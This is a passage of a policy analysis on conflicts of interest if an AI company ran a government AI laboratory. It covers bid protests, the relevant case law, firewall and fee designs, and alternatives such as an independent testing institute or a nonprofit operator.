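A company can protest a contract award to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either way, the company must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the result. GAO normally decides within 100 days, and a prompt protest usually puts the contract on hold. Unlike the court, which can issue orders, GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply.

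Companies can also complain to the agency itself. Under a change proposed in June 2026, companies that request an independent review within the agency could receive a redacted copy of the agency's final technical evaluation, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules*.

An excluded company can also object. SmallGovCon's *GAO Checks the Math* describes a Court of Federal Claims ruling that an agency had been too cautious in rejecting a bidder for impaired objectivity. If DOE excluded the example vendor, it would have to defend that decision as carefully as a decision to hire the vendor.

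### Deference and "hard facts"

Three rulings by the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, largely determine how closely judges examine these decisions.

*Axiom Resource Management v. United States* (2009) concerned support work that the military health system had awarded to a Lockheed Martin company. The lower court had found the plan for handling Lockheed's conflicts inadequate. The appeals court overturned that ruling, holding that conflicts depend on the facts of each case and that contracting officers have considerable discretion in judging both the conflicts and any plan to mitigate them. A judge may ask whether the officer's decision was arbitrary but may not start over and write a better plan.

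In *PAI Corporation v. United States* (2010), which arose from a DOE contract, the court said that a contracting officer must always look for conflicts, but that the FAR requires the officer to formally resolve a potential conflict only when it is significant. A protester also needs "hard facts" to show a conflict, not just suspicion or inference.

In *Turner Construction v. United States* (2011), the court applied that standard to GAO's reasoning. The Army had hired Turner to build a hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. AECOM, which had helped the Army prepare the project through a joint venture, was in talks to buy Turner's design subcontractor. GAO upheld protests from two rivals and recommended that the Army end Turner's contract, which it did. The courts found no hard facts to support GAO's conclusion that Turner's team had gained an unfair advantage, and Turner got the contract back.

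Under Turner, DOE could not safely exclude the example laboratory's vendor just because GAO recommended doing so. If GAO's recommendation had no rational basis, following it would be unlawful.

Some conflicts can still be proved under this standard. In the NetStar case, decided the same year as Turner, records showed that the winner's employees could open files containing a rival's labor rates. An AI company's rivals would rarely have such strong evidence when the information is a method someone remembers, and any access records would belong to the vendor or DOE.

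GAO similarly defers to agencies, as it did in the Norfolk case. It will not overrule a serious investigation "absent clear evidence that the agency's conclusion is unreasonable" (quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Recent GAO Decision Provides Insight*, 2025). Successful protests therefore often concern conflicts that an agency barely examined.

GAO found in *DirectViz Solutions, LLC* (2025) that the Army had unreasonably concluded that the winner's work on a related order could not create a conflict. GAO upheld a protest by MANDEX against the Navy for the same reason. The Federal Election Commission lost a protest by Castro & Company over an accounting contract worth only $1.8 million because it had not adequately investigated or documented a possible conflict, according to Ward and Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests*.

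Protests also fail regularly. Pillsbury's *Organizational Conflict of Interest (OCI)* reports two that failed in the autumn of 2025, one of them over a $1 billion purchase. In July 2026, GAO granted no relief to another protester with a conflict claim in *Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC* (2026).

This approach has the benefit of encouraging agencies to investigate. But GAO checks the quality of the investigation more closely than whether the result is wise. A thorough memorandum allowing the example vendor to test its own models could survive a protest more easily than a sloppy one imposing much better safeguards.

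### An inquiry that missed the obvious question

An investigation can fail because officials ask only one side, as happened in GAO's *Viderity Inc.--Costs* (September 1, 2026). That case concerned a personal conflict rather than an organizational one, but officials investigating a laboratory could make the same mistake.

The Department of the Interior issued Bixal Solutions an order for communications support. Viderity protested, alleging that one of the government's evaluators had advised Bixal about the competition. The contracting officer spoke to the evaluator, who said in a declaration that she had never been Bixal's consultant. On May 21, the department told GAO there was no conflict. Six days later, Bixal told the department that it had signed a purchase order with the evaluator in May 2025 for expert advice on the upcoming competition.

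The department then agreed to look at the award again, but argued that it should not have to pay Viderity's costs, since a business relationship did not prove that the evaluator had influenced anything. GAO answered that Viderity did not have to prove influence to recover its costs. A reasonable inquiry would have included asking Bixal, and the department would then never have denied that any relationship existed. GAO recommended paying the costs of that part of the protest, including lawyers' fees. It did not decide whether Bixal could keep the order, a question the department was still considering.

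At the example laboratory, DOE should therefore check a tester's statement about ties to the vendor against the vendor's personnel and pay records. Those records might show a promised job or a stock grant that the tester did not mention.

### How waivers fare in protests

A waiver is much harder to challenge than a mitigation plan. In *AT&T Government Solutions, Inc.* (2013), a separate case from AT&T's earlier win against the Navy, GAO confirmed that it checks only whether a waiver meets section 9.503, not whether hiring the company was a good idea. The waiver must be in writing, state the extent of the conflict and have the right official's approval.

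An agency can also sign a waiver after a protest begins, which may leave GAO with little to decide about the conflict. DOE could waive the conflict if it seemed likely to lose a protest over a weak firewall at the example laboratory. The Court of Federal Claims can still review whether the waiver was rational, but, like GAO, it must defer to the agency.

The proposal would give protesters more grounds for a challenge, because an agency would have to explain why other remedies would not work. A rival could then argue that DOE had never considered using an independent testing firm.

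### Who cannot object

The protest system relies on losing bidders to challenge awards, and a competition to run a frontier AI laboratory might have very few. If only the example vendor bid, there would be none. Other potential operators could object to the terms of the competition before bids were due, but only if they were serious about bidding.

Many of the people with the most to lose would not qualify to protest the operating contract. A rival that sends its models to the laboratory for testing, but does not want to run it, is not a bidder for that contract. It could protest only if an agency such as the Treasury later used a slanted test in a purchase the rival was competing for. Members of the public who rely on the government's judgment about which models are safe have no right to protest.

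Outside review is also limited for purchases by the laboratory, because GAO does not hear protests about subcontracts unless the agency that awarded the main contract has asked it to. If the laboratory bought the vendor's model for its researchers, a rival would have to rely on DOE to check that the competition had been fair.

Even a rival with the right to protest might keep quiet. It may want to sell models to the same department, and the same testers may evaluate its next model. It might also hope for a similar waiver.

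Once a contract is awarded, GAO generally treats how it is run as a matter for the agency and the contractor. If the vendor bought another AI company in the laboratory's fourth year, the contracting officer would decide whether that created an unacceptable conflict. A possible replacement operator could protest if DOE later gave the vendor a new contract without competition, but that might be many years away.

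The government can sue a contractor that hides a conflict. The Department of Justice sued SAIC on this ground because the company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reusing slightly radioactive material while working with companies that could benefit from the policy. In 2010, an appeals court accepted that a claim for payment could be false if the contractor concealed that it had broken its promise to avoid conflicts, but threw out the verdict on that point because of faulty jury instructions. The threat of a lawsuit helps deter concealment, but it would do little about a conflict that the vendor had disclosed and DOE had waived.

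### Discretion when there are few suppliers

A contracting officer's threat to disqualify a company is less believable when few companies can do the work. The Pentagon chose only four companies for its frontier AI contracts in July 2025. If DOE disqualified one of the few companies able to run the example laboratory, the laboratory could be delayed for years. The officer who refused a waiver would be blamed for the delay, while the harm from a slightly biased test might never be discovered.

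The pressure would grow after DOE awarded the contract. By the fifth year, the laboratory's staff and methods would be closely tied to the vendor, and DOE might hesitate to end the contract over anything short of a scandal. The vendor would know this when it negotiated changes to its conflict plan.

There is still a good case for discretion. A strict rule would exclude every company that sells frontier models, because each would have much the same conflict as the example vendor. DOE would then have to choose an operator without a frontier AI business, such as a university or a nonprofit, and that operator might take years to learn what the vendor already knows. Officials can also be too strict, as the Navy was when it disqualified AT&T over products the Navy did not use.

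This argument is strongest for job (a), because few companies can train frontier models. It is much weaker for job (b), since an independent tester could draw on the vendor's knowledge of its model. The shortage would therefore justify a waiver for the training work, but not one that also let the vendor judge its rivals.

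## A conflict plan for an AI company running a government laboratory

DOE could write the same division into a conflict plan. The example vendor would train models for the government but not judge the commercial models it and its rivals sell. It would keep job (a), give up job (b) and keep a small part of job (c).

| | Job (a): training models | Job (b): testing models | Job (c): advising agencies |
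|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Separate company, staff and computers, with a waiting period before staff return to the vendor | An independent body tests the vendor's and rivals' models | The laboratory only answers technical questions in writing, and the vendor cannot bid on purchases it advised on |
| Who checks | An auditor hired by DOE | The agency that sponsors the testing body | The buying agency's contracting officer |
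| Evidence of a breach | File transfers, unusual numbers of queries, staff moves | Laboratory scores for commercial models in an agency's purchase file | Matching passages in the laboratory's answers and the agency's work statement |
| Remaining risk | Remembered methods | A vendor that trains its models to do well on the tests | Advice given by phone |

The Treasury could, for example, ask the laboratory how much computing power a certain kind of model needs, but Treasury staff would write the work statement themselves. Before inviting bids, the contracting officer could check the work statement for passages copied from the laboratory's answers.

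### The terms of the plan

The vendor would set up a subsidiary solely to run the laboratory, with its own board to choose the director and set executives' pay. But a separate board does not guarantee much independence from the vendor unless the contract says who may sit on it. Until the end of 2023, the chair of the board at Sandia's operator was also the president of a Honeywell Aerospace division, according to the Department of Energy's *Modification 0212* (2024). This arrangement is normal for a subsidiary, and it may do little harm at a laboratory whose main products have no commercial market. At the example laboratory, however, the equivalent could be a board chaired by the head of the vendor's chatbot business.

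The contract should therefore require that the chair and a majority of the directors have no recent ties to the vendor. The vendor could appoint the other directors, since it would guarantee the subsidiary's obligations. Its appointees would see budgets and safety reports but not training methods. Under company law, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are usually expected to serve its owner, so the subsidiary's charter would have to put the conflict terms ahead of the vendor's interests.

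Two terms in the Sandia contract would need to change for an AI laboratory. The version that the Department of Energy (2023) posted encourages the operator to use its corporate parent's systems and assessments to judge its own performance. This is sensible for accounting or building safety, but the vendor should have no part in assessing the laboratory's research. The contract's terms on who owns records also treat letters and emails between the operator and corporate headquarters as a separate category. The example contract should give the auditor a clear right to read them, because a request for a favor would probably appear in them.

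Laboratory staff would hold no stock in the vendor, including stock it had promised them but not yet delivered. If 100 researchers moved from the vendor, each with $2 million in promised stock, replacing it all at once would take $200 million in cash. It would be cheaper to fix the value of each person's stock on the day they moved and have the vendor pay that amount in cash on the original schedule. The researchers would then no longer gain if the vendor's share price rose. The vendor would have to put the money in a separate account, since otherwise the researchers would worry about displeasing the company that owed them $2 million each. But the auditor would not easily find stock that a researcher's spouse had bought.

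Researchers who left the laboratory would wait twelve months before joining the vendor's commercial staff. Twelve months is a guess at how long most training methods stay valuable, and some would surely last longer. DOE could shorten the wait for researchers if the laboratory had published the methods they worked on. The wait would apply only to jobs with the vendor, so a researcher could join a rival the next day. This could make the competition fairer by spreading the knowledge.

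The Sandia contract has a penalty that DOE could adapt. If the operator removes or reassigns one of its key managers within two years without approval, it forfeits two years of that person's reimbursable pay. Under the same terms, a vendor that took back a researcher earning $1 million a year would forfeit $2 million. The vendor might pay that for someone who could fix its next model, so the contract should also treat an early return as a breach of the conflict plan.

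The laboratory would have its own computers, and DOE would hold the encryption keys to the weights of the government's models. The vendor could send its training software into the laboratory, but nothing could leave until a DOE official had reviewed it. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, so a stolen copy would probably show up in transfer records. Training a commercial model on a laboratory model's answers would take a huge number of queries, which would also leave records. But a list of the ten most useful training settings would be short enough for someone to take out without leaving such records.

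These limits would make the laboratory's work harder. The vendor's commercial engineers could not easily help with a software fault they were not allowed to see. The laboratory's version of the software might gradually fall behind the commercial one, which would give both sides a good reason to ask for exceptions. Officials should remember that each of Ramo-Wooldridge's exceptions looked reasonable. An outside engineer could review each request, and DOE could publish the number granted every year.

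A ban on testing commercial models would need a small exception. Laboratory researchers have to know how the models they train compare with others, so the exception would let them run comparisons using the access that any customer can buy. They could not publish the results or give them to another agency. If one of their scores appeared in a Treasury purchase file, a breach would be easy to prove. The independent body would test the government's own models before agencies relied on them, because otherwise the laboratory would be evaluating its own work.

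Finally, DOE would hire an auditor, who would report to the contracting officer and publish a yearly summary. Sandia's approach in fiscal 2019 was less independent. Its conflict staff checked their own program and met every quarter with their counterparts at three other nuclear weapons sites to compare methods, Sandia National Laboratories reported. Honeywell has a stake in the operators of at least two of those sites, and one of the meetings took place at its aerospace business. Such meetings can spread good ideas, but people who share a parent company may overlook the same problems.

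The auditor could have conflicts too. Publishing the plan would help, since a rival might notice something the auditor missed. In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories offered a copy of its conflict plan to anyone who asked.

### What the vendor would earn and give up

Whether the vendor would accept and follow this plan depends partly on money. In fiscal 2024, Sandia's operator had a fixed fee of $12,087,270 for outside sponsors' work that was estimated to cost $1,343,030,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Modification 0192*. The fee was 0.9 percent of the estimated cost, the highest rate the contract allows for this work. At that rate, the vendor would earn $18 million a year from the example laboratory, which costs $2 billion a year to run.

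A 1 percent rise in the vendor's $50 billion revenue would be worth $500 million a year, about 28 times as much. One good training method or one flattering test result that banks and hospitals noticed could plausibly produce a rise of that size.

A broad ban on later contracts would also cost the vendor far more than the fee. If DOE barred the vendor from all federal model sales for three years, the vendor would give up $1.2 billion in revenue and earn $54 million in fees.

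Only part of the vendor's sales revenue would be profit, because it has to pay for computers and staff to serve its customers. DOE would reimburse most of the laboratory's costs, so much of the fee could be profit. If the vendor kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, the $500 million would yield $100 million, still more than five times the fee. The three-year ban would cost the vendor more than it earned in fees if its profit on federal sales was above 4.5 cents on the dollar.

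The 0.9 percent rate is only illustrative. Sandia's operator earned 1.0 to 1.1 percent of the budget for its main DOE work in fiscal years 2019 through 2021, based on figures in the contract. Fees at other laboratories are higher. Livermore's operator earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million award fee in fiscal 2025, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us*, published by Tri-Valley CAREs, a community group critical of the laboratory. A fee of $51.1 million would be just over 2.5 percent of the example laboratory's budget.

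The table shows the revenue that would be at stake for each dollar of fee. The two narrower bans would also last three years. One would cover a quarter of the vendor's federal sales, or $100 million a year, and the other a single purchase worth $20 million a year.

| Fee rate | Yearly fee | 1% rise in the vendor's revenue | Ban on all federal sales | Ban on a quarter of federal sales | Ban on one purchase |
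|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | $18 million | 28 | 22 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.1% | $22 million | 23 | 18 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 2.5% | $50 million | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | $100 million | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Narrowing the ban would affect the vendor's decision more than any likely increase in the fee would. The vendor might well accept a ban on one purchase for a fee of 0.9 percent, but even with a fee of 5 percent, it would need other reasons, such as knowledge or prestige, to accept a ban on all federal sales. The fee would have to be a quarter of the laboratory's budget to match a 1 percent rise in revenue.

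However, a narrow ban is not necessarily better for the government. It removes the reward for slanting advice on the purchases it covers, but not for slanting anything else. The plan could use a narrow ban safely only because it also takes testing away from the laboratory and limits the laboratory's advice to technical questions.

The vendor would probably ask DOE to relax the ban later. An officer considering such a request from an affiliate could, under the 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, look at existing controls, financial ties, the flow of information, overlapping work and who controls each company. The vendor would do badly on at least two of these, because it would own the laboratory's operator outright and both companies would train frontier models.

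### Why the fee is a weak penalty

A higher fee would make the vendor more careful only if the vendor could lose the money for a breach. Sandia's operator could earn about $37.4 million on its main work in fiscal 2025, but $26.7 million of that was a fixed fee paid monthly. The other $10.7 million depended on the yearly evaluation, and the operator earned 92 percent of it, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). It therefore lost only about $850,000.

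NNSA divides the award fee among several goals. One of them, covering security, finance, legal work and purchasing, was worth $1,067,309. The operator earned 85 percent of that, so its shortcomings in all four areas combined cost it about $160,000. Violating a conflict plan would probably count against a goal like this one. If DOE split the example vendor's $18 million fee in the same proportions, the vendor would have roughly $500,000 at stake, a thousandth of what a 1 percent rise in revenue would bring.

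DOE could make the whole fee depend on following the plan, but the penalty would still be too small. A vendor that made $100 million in profit from a breach would lose only one year's fee, $18 million, so it would come out ahead even if DOE caught every breach.

A stronger penalty would take away three years of fees and bar the vendor from all federal sales for three years. If the vendor makes a profit of 20 cents on the dollar, this would cost it about $294 million. A vendor that cared only about money would then obey if DOE caught more than about one breach in three. DOE might catch that share of weight thefts, because they leave records, but it would have very little chance of doing so when the breach is the use of remembered methods.

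The threat works only if the vendor still has federal sales to lose. If DOE imposed a full ban at the start, it would have little left to take away later except the fee. This is another reason to start with a narrow ban and reserve a broad one for serious breaches. The contract could also require the parent company to pay a fixed sum for a breach, although courts generally enforce such terms only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm.

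These figures leave out the vendor's reputation, which may well be the strongest deterrent. If DOE caught the vendor taking a government model, banks and hospitals might wonder what it did with their data. Losing even 1 percent of its other customers would cost it far more than the fee. But most customers would never hear about a small breach, and might not care that the vendor had learned from a failed government experiment.

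### Leaving all three jobs with the vendor

Instead of the plan above, DOE could let the vendor do all three jobs and have outside auditors watch it closely. The best argument for this simpler design is speed, because the people who train the models could quickly turn what they know into new tests. If a model behaved strangely in a test on Monday, a training specialist in the next room might explain it by Tuesday. DOE would also have only one contract to manage.

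The main drawback is that nobody would have much reason to trust the test results. If the vendor's model ranked first, rivals would suspect bias, and the government could not easily tell whether they were right. Even an honest result would be less useful to the Treasury, because its officials might need to pay for a second opinion.

The 2025 proposal also warns that some risks may be unacceptable under any mitigation plan, such as when a contractor advises an agency on policy while having significant financial ties to the industry concerned. The example vendor would have such ties to nearly every company it tested. An officer could still accept the risk or ask for a waiver, but would have to defend that choice when more neutral testers were available.

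### Moving the tests to a National AI Laboratory

In the design closest to the plan above, the vendor trains models and another institution tests them. No testing institution of the necessary scale exists yet, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one. The National AI Laboratory would be an FFRDC sponsored by the Department of Commerce. It would develop ways to measure AI models, look for security risks, and help with technical standards and export controls. It would also help write purchasing guidelines for federal agencies, so it could take over much of job (c).

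The federation suggests that a university or nonprofit could run NAIL. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small group already at Commerce with relevant expertise, would oversee it. The center has to follow federal hiring rules, and the federation notes that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government employees. Senior researchers earn at least five times the limit. NAIL could offer higher pay than the government can, along with the freedom to publish.

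The strongest argument for this design is that it keeps the vendor's rare skill while removing the conflict that a plan handles worst. Moving testing also costs much less than moving training, because testers can work on models that companies have already built. The federation describes a small prototype that would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the size of the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

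A budget of $130 million would be 6.5 percent of the example laboratory's cost, and DOE could recover some of it by removing testing from the vendor's contract. The federation estimates that computing would cost millions of dollars a year. That may be too low now that testers have to run AI agents on long tasks, but the whole institution would still cost far less than the laboratory.

The cost would be harder to justify by better purchasing alone. Slanted tests might add $40 million a year to federal spending on the vendor's models, which is less than a third of the full version's budget. Avoiding that spending might pay for the small version. The case for the full version depends on its other work and on the harm that an honest tester could prevent by finding a serious security flaw.

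The main drawbacks are delay and the difficulty of coordinating two institutions. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which Commerce also sponsors, took 17 months from its first notice in April 2013 to the contract award in September 2014. The department must publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing source can meet the need, and submit its plan to the White House procurement policy office. If the vendor started training before NAIL opened, someone would have to test its models in the meantime.

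Separation could also make the tests worse. NAIL's staff would need the vendor's help to understand its models, and the vendor could be slow to respond. The contract to run the laboratory should require the vendor to answer the testers' questions within a set time. NAIL could also compare how quickly different companies replied, which might embarrass the slow ones.

NAIL would not be completely neutral either, because the federation wants it to promote the adoption of American AI products abroad. That goal would give NAIL no reason to favor one American company over another, but it might make the staff reluctant to announce a flaw that all the American models shared. Commerce could reduce this problem by letting NAIL publish its test results without approval from the officials in charge of exports.

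Finally, moving the tests would not remove what the vendor learned from job (a), so the separate computers, waiting period and audits would still be necessary.

### A nonprofit operator that buys vendors' models

DOE could also hire an operator with no AI products to sell, which would be the usual choice. Of the 16 laboratories with FFRDC status on the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), universities and nonprofit institutes run 14 without an industrial partner. Companies share in running Livermore, and Honeywell runs Sandia. The July 2026 list includes no AI developer as an operator.

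The best argument for a nonprofit is that it could compare vendors without owning one of them. It could use one company's model for chemistry and another's for writing code, and change suppliers if a better model appeared. AI companies already work with laboratories they do not run. Amazon Web Services is developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory to reduce costs and speed up projects, and OpenAI works with several of the department's laboratories, according to FedScoop. OpenAI has described combining frontier models with the national laboratories' expertise as a way to speed up discovery, and it did not need to operate a laboratory to offer this.

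The example vendor might even prefer to be a supplier. Suppose the nonprofit spent a tenth of its $2 billion budget on models and divided the money equally among four vendors. Each would receive $50 million a year, and if the example vendor kept 20 cents of each dollar as profit, it would make $10 million. That is less than the $18 million fee, but the vendor would avoid a waiting period, an independent board and a ban on other federal sales.

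The main drawback of using a nonprofit is in job (a). A nonprofit could adapt a commercial model to government work, but might need years to hire a team that could train a frontier model from scratch. It could not offer stock, and many of the best researchers would earn less than they do now. Until it built that team, the government would depend on vendors for suitable models. A vendor could raise its prices, withdraw an old model that an agency relied on, or refuse to hand over weights for use on classified computers. Contracts could cover these risks but would give the laboratory less control than training its own model.

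A nonprofit would also have conflicts. It would depend on AI companies for early access to models and perhaps for discounts or donations, and its staff might hope to work for them. These conflicts would be easier to control than the example vendor's, because the nonprofit would have no $50 billion business that could profit from a test result. An independent body should still test any model the nonprofit trained.

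The best design depends mainly on whether the government needs to train its own frontier models. If adapted commercial models are good enough, the nonprofit is the better choice. If they are not, DOE could hire the vendor for the training and leave the tests to NAIL or a similar body. Giving the vendor all three jobs would be hard to defend except temporarily, and DOE should then use the original contract to set an end date for the vendor's testing role.
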